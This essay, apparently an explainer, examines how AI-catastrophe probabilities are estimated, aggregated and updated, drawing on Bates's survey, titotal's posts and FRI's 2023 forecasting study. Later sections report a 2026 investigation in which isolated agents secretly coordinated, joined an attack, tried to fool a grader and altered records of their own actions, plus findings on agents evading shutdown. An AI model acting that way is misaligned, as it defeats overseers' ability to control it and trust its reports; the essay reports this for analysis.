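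Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, and also for the overall risk directly. The average answers for the six steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study the number of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplied the answers together. One simulated forecast might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether humanity could contain a dangerous system. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, but about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

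The results are lopsided because one low answer can make the product small, even if every other answer is high. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. A few large products pull the mean well above the median.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two steps, each with a probability of either 90% or 10%, and that both values are equally likely. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, which is also the product of the two average probabilities (50% × 50%). When the steps are independent, uncertainty about their probabilities spreads out the results without changing the mean.

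The mean of Bates's simulations was about 9.7%. He got 1.6% by using the geometric mean of the odds instead. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, which gives small values much more influence than an ordinary average does. He had also used it to average the answers for each step. Ordinary averages for the six steps multiply to about 9.7%, so the drop from 18.7% to 9.7% came from changing the type of average, and the random sampling had no real effect.

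Critics objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for finding the probability of an event. Suppose a fair coin decides whether humanity faces a 1% risk or a 49% risk. The overall probability of disaster is 25%, and anyone betting on it should use that number, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities can be worse. If the two possible risks are 1% and 99%, it gives about 10% for disaster and about 10% for survival, which don't add up to 100%.

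Bates defended his approach with an example from Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. This works for aliens because the question is how many there are, but when the question is whether a catastrophe will happen, the answer is the average over the possible values of the risk.

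The geometric mean of odds has a good record for combining different people's forecasts, but most of Bates's 5,000 simulated forecasters don't correspond to real people, because the simulation mixed answers from different people. This mixing lowers the arithmetic mean when some people are more worried than others at every step. For example, if one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers that mean to 2.6%.

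Bates found that answers to different questions were only modestly correlated, but the correlation still raised the mean estimate. The mean was about 17% when he kept each respondent's six answers together and 9.7% when he mixed answers across respondents. His headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising from 1.6% to about 7% when he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step.

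The survey therefore suggests that this small, self-selected group put the risk at roughly 10% to 20%, not 1.6%. Bates put less weight on the 1.6% than on his finding that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That finding also depends on mixing people's answers, but it could be useful. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth finding out which before choosing a policy. Bates suggested studying whether people could contain a hostile AI, because the answers to that question best distinguished his low-risk results from his high-risk ones.

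### The humble cosmologist

In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* (2024), the blogger titotal illustrates an awkward consequence of using the mean. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a computer simulation whose operators will shut it down. He says he has no idea. When she insists, he tries to express his ignorance with a very wide distribution, giving a 1% chance that the true risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%.

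The median of this distribution is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is 0.43%, and about nine-tenths of that mean comes from the last of the cosmologist's hundred ranges. The journalist reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, and the cosmologist demands a retraction.

In a sequel, the cosmologist can press a button that would permanently protect humanity from a simulation shutdown but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the universe. He should press it if he goes by the mean probability of a shutdown. titotal would refuse, and thinks that averaging in this way favours dangers that nobody can disprove. The estimated risk of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about one in a million this century, partly because astronomers have good evidence about asteroids. The cosmologist has no evidence about simulations, yet his estimate of the risk of a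 shutdown is thousands of times higher.

The journalist's arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be in the distribution. In a reply to the post, Will Howard points out that the mean depends heavily on the arbitrary lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the cosmologist had spread his belief evenly down to 10⁻¹⁰, the mean would be about 4.3%, and with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ it would be about 0.043%. Ignorance alone is no reason to choose any of these limits. His distribution also gives a 1% chance to a risk above 10%, which is a substantial claim, and his horror at the headline suggests that he didn't believe it.

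The same thing happens with more ordinary numbers. titotal describes Harriet, who is undecided between three views of AI. She gives 5% to a view on which doom is almost certain, 70% to one on which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one on which it has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Her P(doom) is 5.7%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the first view. If she lowered that view to 0.5% and moved the difference to the second, her P(doom) would be about 1.2%. She could spend years refining the second and third views without changing her estimate that much.

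Owen Cotton-Barratt, also replying to the post, thinks a fairer headline would have said that an expert sees a 1% chance that we live in a high-risk world. Its readers would want to know whether the 1% was a considered judgement. Someone reading a P(doom) like Harriet's would likewise want to know how she arrived at 5%, because "I can't rule it out" is consistent with both 5% and one in a million.

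### Whether a middling estimate is modest

Estimates from similar starting points can differ by several orders of magnitude. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* begins with a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten. He argues that every such estimate involves some made-up numbers, and that a probability has no natural limits to prevent a huge mistake, whereas someone guessing the population of Tanzania at least knows that it isn't 20 billion.

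Having data may not make an estimate much more reliable. The recorded death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a clear mathematical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. A slight curve in the trend could make that probability a thousand times smaller.

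How researchers ask for a probability can affect the answer more than the data does. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. At least one of the medians must be far off, but the experiment can't show which.

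His other reasons include errors that build up over many steps, groupthink, and ordinary biases such as overestimating dangers that are easy to picture from films. Some of these would raise estimates and others would lower them. For example, people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, which would make them underestimate new dangers. The list explains well why the estimates vary so much, but it doesn't favour either the skeptics or the concerned group.

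People often respond to this much uncertainty by avoiding extreme probabilities. They think that giving an estimate of 0.01% or 99% would require more knowledge than anyone can have about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Even someone who takes the danger seriously might distrust an estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, because people are more likely to develop and spread arguments for alarming conclusions than for dull ones.

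titotal calls one form of this response humility bias. He imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the probability that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. He has in effect assumed that anything he doesn't understand has at least a 1-in-20 chance of happening.

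Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. Extreme probabilities are often right, so their size alone doesn't make them overconfident. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about high probabilities when he criticizes forecasters who avoid assigning them to each stage of an argument. Someone who lowers their estimate of catastrophe from 95% to 50% out of modesty is claiming that humanity has an even chance of survival, and that claim needs reasons too.

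But a lottery has a known number of tickets, and geologists can date past eruptions. A forecaster without that kind of knowledge has to base confidence on an argument, which may be flawed. titotal defends one such argument. An essay on asteroids had said it would be overconfident to put the chance of someone deliberately steering one into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. He replies that fewer than one person in 10,000 would want to kill billions of people, that a plot would need dozens or hundreds of accomplices, and that hitting a planet is harder than missing it. The first reason is weak by itself, since one in 10,000 of the world's population is about 800,000 people. The need for accomplices is a much stronger reason, because it would stop nearly all of them.

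Someone with a P(doom) of 0.01% needs a reason for it that would still hold if their other assumptions about AI were wrong. Someone at 99% needs an equally robust reason to think that every possible way of surviving will fail. Someone without such a reason should move toward their fallback, the probability they would give if their argument were wrong. That fallback will be near the middle only if they have grounds for putting it there.

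## Which evidence should change the number

Wherever someone starts, new evidence should move them by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Two people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still change their estimates by very different amounts. Suppose both read that AI agents have broken into a company's computers, and both think this news is three times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as it would be otherwise. One starts with a P(doom) of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Tripling the odds gives 3 to 4, or 43%, a rise of 23 percentage points. The other starts at the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832, and goes to 0.36%, a rise of about a quarter of a point.

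How frightening an event is should affect the estimate only through the likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability if AI is dangerous divided by its probability if AI is not. An impressive new model is therefore almost no evidence for someone who expected it in either case.

The rule also limits what people can expect of their own future opinions. Let U be the catastrophe and C some future observation, such as a failed safety test:

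P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × P(not C)

This is the same formula used for flawed arguments, with an observation in place of the argument's soundness. It also implies that a coherent person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, so they can't expect evidence to make them more worried on average.

Forecasters can still know which way their estimates will probably move. Carlsmith, whose six premises gave a 5% risk, explains this in an essay on predictable updating. If someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, then when they read the result in the newspaper, there is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero even though a rise is nearly certain.

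People should also give at most a 1-in-x chance to their credence ever growing x times larger. Carlsmith applies this limit to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%. At that level, Thorstad could give at most a 1-in-10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would take him above 0.2%. The same limit means that someone who is 99.99% confident of doom must be at least 99% sure that they will never drop to 99%.

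### Changes of mind people could have seen coming

Carlsmith thinks many people break these limits without noticing. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put P(doom) at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% otherwise, so their P(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is a long way off and hard to picture, so today they say 10%. When the model arrives and is scary smart, as they expected, they jump to 50%.

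He compares them to recruits who go to war knowing that trenches are unpleasant and friends will die, but are still shocked when it happens because they hadn't absorbed what they knew. He says he made the same mistake with his own 5% estimate. He had given a 65% chance to advanced, goal-directed AI by 2070, so his estimate implied only about an 8% risk if such systems arrived. When he pictured himself facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest.

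Halfway through the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, a skeptic whose forecast was one in 100 million guessed on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. The participant recalled, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low", and raised it tenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues report a second tenfold increase, made "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

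The first increase was sound in principle, but the participant needed to justify its size. If the forecast would stay at one in 100 million in the uneventful half of cases, a tenfold increase today is right only if the forecast would rise nineteenfold in the other half. The participant gave no figure for that rise.

This method assumes that the future self is the better judge. A person with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they board, but they shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self more than his present one about AI, because his future self will have seen more of it. He adds that if he meets an advanced system and feels calmer, he should take that as seriously as he would have taken fear.

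A predictable rise in estimated risk isn't always a mistake. In an example credited to the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger is travelling down a river by boat. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passenger's risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. The passenger will probably find no sign, which means there is a waterfall and the risk rises to 10%, but will probably still survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and likely to be safe, may be in the same position. They should expect to grow more worried as it approaches, but only as much as the passenger does. If the passenger's estimate jumps to 50% when no sign appears, either the passenger has learned something else about the waterfall or the first estimate was wrong.

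### Whether an argument counts before anyone has seen the danger

In Bayesian terms, the two groups in the 2023 study gave different likelihood ratios to the same theoretical argument. Concerned participants thought it should change people's estimates now, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first.

There is a good case for the skeptics' standard. Clever people have been wrong with persuasive theories, as Lord Kelvin was about the age of the Earth, and a theory about superintelligence is harder to check than his was. Blake, one of the skeptics, quoted a researcher's remark that most fields can test their arguments by observation or mathematics, while work on AI risk has neither. Skeptics accepted that AI systems might seek power as a step towards other goals, but said that theory shows only that this is possible. One objected that deception takes effort, so honest systems would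 tend to perform better. Another made a similar point about violence, which predators use sparingly because it is risky. Reasoning alone will not show how this effort and risk weigh against the benefits in real systems, but experiments might.

The record of failed theories makes a persuasive argument weaker evidence of danger. Suppose people can construct a persuasive argument for 90% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones. Hearing such an argument then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Each new failure is a reason to raise the 30%, which brings the ratio closer to 1. At 1 the argument would be no evidence at all, but that requires persuasive arguments to be as easy to find for imaginary dangers as for real ones, which seems too strong an assumption. Still, a ratio of 3 would raise Laplace's 0.03% to only 0.09%. Reaching the concerned group's 20% would take a ratio of more than 800, which persuasiveness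 alone can't provide. The concerned group has to show that the argument's particular premises are true, or start from a higher prior.

Someone who waits for a demonstration still has to make forecasts. Carlsmith imagines a doubter who will stay below one in a thousand until there is "a paper in *Nature*". If the doubter thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would take them above 1%, they should already be above one in a thousand. They also have to rely on theory, because estimating the chance of the demonstration requires some view of AI.

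The strongest worry about the skeptics' standard is that proof may come too late. Drivers usually think a crash is unlikely until a second before impact. If AI catastrophe is like that, someone who waits for a demonstration will stay calm until nothing can be done. Skeptics mostly expected that dangerous systems would cause smaller harms first and that people would respond. So part of the apparent dispute about method is a factual dispute about whether warnings will come before the danger.

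Carlsmith expects some clues to arrive in time, though he takes seriously the risk that things will look fine until they suddenly aren't. He also objects when worried people use this possibility to shield their view from evidence. He once overheard one of them say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That breaks the averaging rule, because if a bad test result would raise a person's P(doom), a good result must lower it by at least a little.

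### Measuring what would change someone's mind

FRI tried to get both groups to commit themselves in advance. For each possible crux, participants gave the chance that it would happen and their P(doom) if it did. The researchers worked out the P(doom) if it didn't, using the averaging formula. They then scored every question by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer:

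VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between an updated credence q and the old credence p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The measure is zero if the answer doesn't change the forecast. It also gives a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than the difference of 0.1 percentage points would suggest, which matters for people with very low forecasts.

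Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with a concerned participant at 25% who finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. It would be good news. If it happens, their P(doom) falls to 6.1%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, which match the published scores, the sum is:

| Answer | Chance | New P(doom) | Divergence from 25% | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
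| It happens | 20% | 6.1% | 0.0543 | 0.0109 |
| It doesn't | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |

The total is about 0.013. The most this person could learn from any question is 0.244, the value of being told outright whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the crux is worth about 5% of the maximum. The example also illustrates Carlsmith's point. This person will probably become more worried, but the 80% chance that their estimate rises by 4.7 points is balanced by a 20% chance that it falls by 18.9.

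The most informative question for a typical concerned participant had a value of 5%. For a typical skeptic the figure was nearly 10%, but skeptics' forecasts were so low that even a complete answer would have taught them little in absolute terms. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government would require AI testing. The groups shared no top questions except those about whether people they trusted would change their minds. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

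A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. FRI therefore used another score, the value of discrimination, which is the disagreement between two people today minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. It measured disagreement by adding the divergence of each person's forecast from the other's. Since the two may also disagree about how likely the crux is, the formula combines their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The score is positive if the answer should bring them closer together and negative if it should drive them further apart.

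### The best crux, and one that moved only one side

The best question for bringing the groups together was about METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". In its two versions, this was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The typical pair was Blake and Yael:

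| | Chance of the finding | P(doom) now | If METR finds it | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The study's estimate of a 5% narrowing comes from this pair. Rosenberg and colleagues apparently get their final gap of 21.48 percentage points by reducing the original gap by 5.35%. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points.

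The expected agreement comes entirely from the chance that METR doesn't find the feared abilities by 2030, which was the study's best prospect for agreement. If METR doesn't find them, Yael becomes less worried and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. If it does, Yael becomes more worried, Blake hardly moves, and the gap grows to more than 30 points.

Blake reacted less than most skeptics. The median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance and would have raised P(doom) from 0.1% to 1% after seeing it, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten. These answers are consistent, but a demand for demonstrations can explain little of the gap between the two groups, because even the most relevant demonstration on the list would have left the median skeptic at 1%. A skeptic who accepted the concerned group's 25% chance of the finding, and kept the same estimates of P(doom) with and without it, would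 have started with a P(doom) of about 0.3% before any test.

The concerned group's reaction is harder to interpret. Their median P(doom) after a positive finding was 25%, the same as at the start. Some thought a positive finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Others thought it would show that evaluators were doing their job and that governments might respond. Some thought the two effects would cancel out.

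The groups' attitudes to theory differed most clearly on another question, whether there would be a theoretical solution to alignment "that most people who thought about this carefully agree should work". Both groups gave this a 5% chance by 2030. Such a solution would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, reducing the odds by a factor of 16, and left the median skeptic's at 0.1%.

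That fits the view that skeptics ignore theory even when it is reassuring, but there are other explanations. The concerned group was to choose the experts who judged the solution, and skeptics had little trust in those experts. Many skeptics also expected people to solve the problem anyway, so a solution would give them little reason to change their estimates.

All these figures are people's predictions about their own reactions, and there are signs that the predictions were poor. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median P(doom) was 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When they spent about an hour on almost the same question, it was 17%, which meant that the disasters now lowered their forecast instead of raising it. They also expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts within weeks because AI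 had started getting politicians' attention. Participants also disagreed about the direction of some evidence. Ten of the 22 thought that explosive economic growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect.

### Setting the questions beside 2026

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, so an event that hasn't happened yet still can. The table shows where five of them stood in early December 2026. The last two columns give each group's median P(doom) if the event happens and if it doesn't. (The medians can come from different people, so they don't always average to the original forecasts.)

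| Event by 2030 | Position in December 2026 | Concerned: yes / no | Skeptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Not met, with partial evidence | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | Behaviour seen, disabling not established | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
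| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | Not shown by the Hugging Face attack | 18% / 21.3% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | Not met | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Most careful experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Not met | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Some impressive achievements would hardly change either group's estimate. FRI also asked whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution, as judged by a panel of researchers, to the Collatz conjecture, to an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list or to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The median skeptic would go from 0.10% to 0.12% if it did, and the concerned group's median was slightly lower with a solution (20%) than without one (23.8%). Anyone who reacts to such a solution with sudden fear has either learned something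 these participants overlooked or made the mistake Carlsmith describes. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at most intellectual work this century. They disagreed about what it would do then, and solving a mathematical problem provides little evidence about that.

The METR question bears more directly on the dispute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its assessment, in those months, of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This partly supports a positive answer, but the question requires a conclusion that models can do three things under realistic conditions, including resisting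 real attempts to shut them down. An agent that could plausibly start running in secret might not survive once somebody noticed it.

The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they were trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, on a small scale.

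Nobody concluded from this that the agents could replicate themselves or survive a shutdown, so the METR question remains open. The question about disabling a system is harder to judge. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes autonomous hacking, which the agents plainly did. But it also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the AI system because of that behaviour, and stopping a set of test runs is arguably less than that. As for deceiving experts, the agents whose reasoning the investigators read were trying to deceive a grading program, and they wrote this openly.

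The investigation covered mainly one week, left out related incidents before and after, and relied on material that OpenAI supplied and could redact. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment for the work.

### How people reacted to the attack

FRI kept its participants anonymous, so the only public reactions are from other people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that her expectations before she started had been badly wrong in five ways. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. She hadn't expected the incident's scale or how much the agents communicated secretly, nor that they would try to undermine the grader and falsify records, or that some would risk failing their own tasks to help the others. Compared with the cheating known to researchers six months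 earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

That figure describes how far Cotra thinks the agents' behaviour had moved along a scale from simple cheating to seizing control, but it could easily be misquoted as a probability of takeover. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, and thinks this could plausibly grow into a takeover. She doesn't give her P(doom) before and after seeing the evidence, so readers can't calculate the likelihood ratio she assigned to it.

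LeCun responded that the agents had done what their makers asked inside badly designed containers. On that reading, the attack is about as likely whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, so he had no reason to change his estimate. A reader of Cotra's post similarly suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for doing so. This explanation is milder than a wish for power, but it isn't reassuring, because it is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Skeptics had said in 2023 that nobody had demonstrated instrumental convergence.

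Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked their own scores for the sake of others, including some that ended their own runs early. This fits LeCun's reading less well, since an agent that was only doing what its makers had asked had no obvious reason to take that risk. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the agents doing the recruiting often looked for others with little left to lose. Still, cooperation of this kind seems more probable if AI systems tend to develop aims that nobody gave them, so a skeptic should probably give it some weight. Even a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a probability of 0.12% only to about 1.2%, so a person could take the attack very seriously and still have a low P(doom).

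Several independent incidents could raise the estimate much more. Five with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 243, enough to raise the same skeptic's estimate to about 23%. But incidents that share a cause, such as one company's training methods or one kind of flawed test, mostly repeat the same evidence. Multiplying their ratios would be the mistake of treating connected steps as separate, and here it would make the estimate too high.

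Cotra also doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and later ones might hide better. If she is right, a year without a visible incident would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that a visible incident has an 80% chance of happening each year if AI is on a dangerous path and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on a dangerous path should lower that to about 6% after a year without a visible incident. If agents on the dangerous path would hide half of their incidents, that person should lower it only to about 16%.

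## Whose judgement to trust

Most people learn about AI from others, so their P(doom) depends partly on whom they believe. Hardly anyone who heard about the attack on Hugging Face, for example, has read the agents' messages. Deference means moving one's credence toward another person's because that person holds it. It often makes sense, as when a patient accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan. But experts disagree about AI risk, so anyone who wants to defer to them has to choose which ones to trust.

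### When rational people must agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people can't agree to disagree. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) state the result in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, two rational Bayesians must have identical credences if they have identical priors and their credences and rationality are common knowledge between them. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

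Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Anna sees a test result that multiplies the odds by four, and Ben sees an independent one that divides them by three. Anna announces 31% and Ben announces 3.6%. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was without seeing it. Both then multiply the original odds by four, divide them by three, and arrive at 13%.

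Bostrom and colleagues consider identical priors the most doubtful of these assumptions, and people clearly don't have identical priors about AI. One person may start from 0.03%, based on humanity's survival record, and another from 15%, based on the large mammals. Even if they then share all their evidence and agree on its strength, their odds will still differ by the original factor of almost 600.

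The common knowledge assumption fails too. Nobody can tell exactly what LeCun and Hubinger believe from "below 1%" and "above 10%". Participants in the 2023 collaboration could see each other's forecasts, but many doubted that the other group was reasoning well, and the theorem requires them to be sure of it. The theorem also assumes that people never misjudge what their evidence implies. The skeptics and the concerned group had mostly read the same material, unlike Anna and Ben, who disagreed because each had seen something the other hadn't.

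### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have asked what people should do when these ideal conditions don't hold. Two people are epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Before they did the sum, each would have said the other was equally likely to be right, and neither can use the disputed sum as proof that the other made the mistake.

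Adam Elga defends a similar position, which philosophers call the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Thomas Kelly had objected to this view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), arguing that what people should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 1%, and one peer says 1% while the other says 31%, splitting the difference takes both to 16%, so the peer who judged the evidence correctly has to give up the right answer because the other was wrong. In later work Kelly accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but he still thinks people should weigh it together with the original evidence.

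Christensen's position is more persuasive for the restaurant bill, where the friends can't tell from their own reasoning who made the mistake. It is harder to apply to AI, because the midpoint between two estimates depends on how they are averaged. The two groups' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. A skeptic who moved to the midpoint would multiply their estimate by 84 under the first method and by 14 under the second.

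The two groups may not regard each other as peers. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about most of the moral and factual questions connected with it. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about those other questions, so she doesn't consider Beth equally likely to be right about abortion. Similarly, a skeptic who thinks long theoretical arguments are unreliable will expect people who rely on them to be wrong about AI. This reasoning is consistent, but it lets anyone dismiss a critic who disagrees with them about enough things. A better reason for discounting someone's judgement would be independent of the dispute, such as a poor forecasting record or ignorance of how the technology works.

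Philosophers also disagree about whether one body of evidence can permit more than one credence in the same claim. Defenders of the uniqueness thesis think it can't. If they are right, at least one of the 2023 groups misjudged the evidence. Permissivists think reasonable people can weigh precedent, simplicity and theory differently without anyone making a mistake. Roger White objected that if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, reasoning your way to one is no better than taking a pill that gives you one at random. Permissivists can reply that a person's own standards still favour one answer, and the pill might give them the other.

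Some degree of permissivism, the view that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable probability, seems right. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior are both reasonable ways to estimate risk from humanity's survival record, and their estimates differ by nearly a factor of two. Accepting both 0.12% and 20% would require a far more permissive view, and someone who held it would still have to decide how worried to be.

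### Whom each group would follow

FRI asked participants in the 2023 project how they would react if particular people changed their minds by 2030. One question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more, up from about 0.4%. Another was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their P(doom) had halved. The last column of the table gives each question's value of information as a share of the maximum. All the figures are group medians.

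| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | P(doom) if it happens | P(doom) if not | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

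The most informative question resolving by 2030 was about superforecasters for the median skeptic and about alignment researchers for the median concerned participant. The skeptics' second most informative question, about lethal technologies, also depended on what a panel of superforecasters would say. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups trust authorities similar to themselves much more than the other side's, though the concerned group would respond more to superforecasters than the skeptics would to alignment researchers. Open hostility wasn't the cause, since seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

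Rosenberg and colleagues see two possible explanations. People may simply go along with their peers, or they may assume that if people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds, something surprising must have happened. The second seems more likely to them, and the concerned group's answers support it. Someone who only copied the alignment researchers would halve their estimate, from 25% to about 12%. The median concerned participant would drop to 6%, presumably because they thought it would take a major advance in alignment to reassure three of those five people.

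The skeptics' answers are harder to interpret. Most skeptics were superforecasters, so they were partly predicting their own behaviour. Even if the median superforecaster reached 5%, the median skeptic would go only to 1%. The question about alignment researchers was about good news, which could do little to lower estimates that were already 0.1%. FRI didn't ask how skeptics would react if the same five researchers doubled their estimates, so the zero in the table may overstate how little skeptics trust them.

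Public statements in 2026 don't suggest that the five are about to become less worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. A concerned participant who stood by their 2023 answers would therefore be moving towards the 32% in the table.

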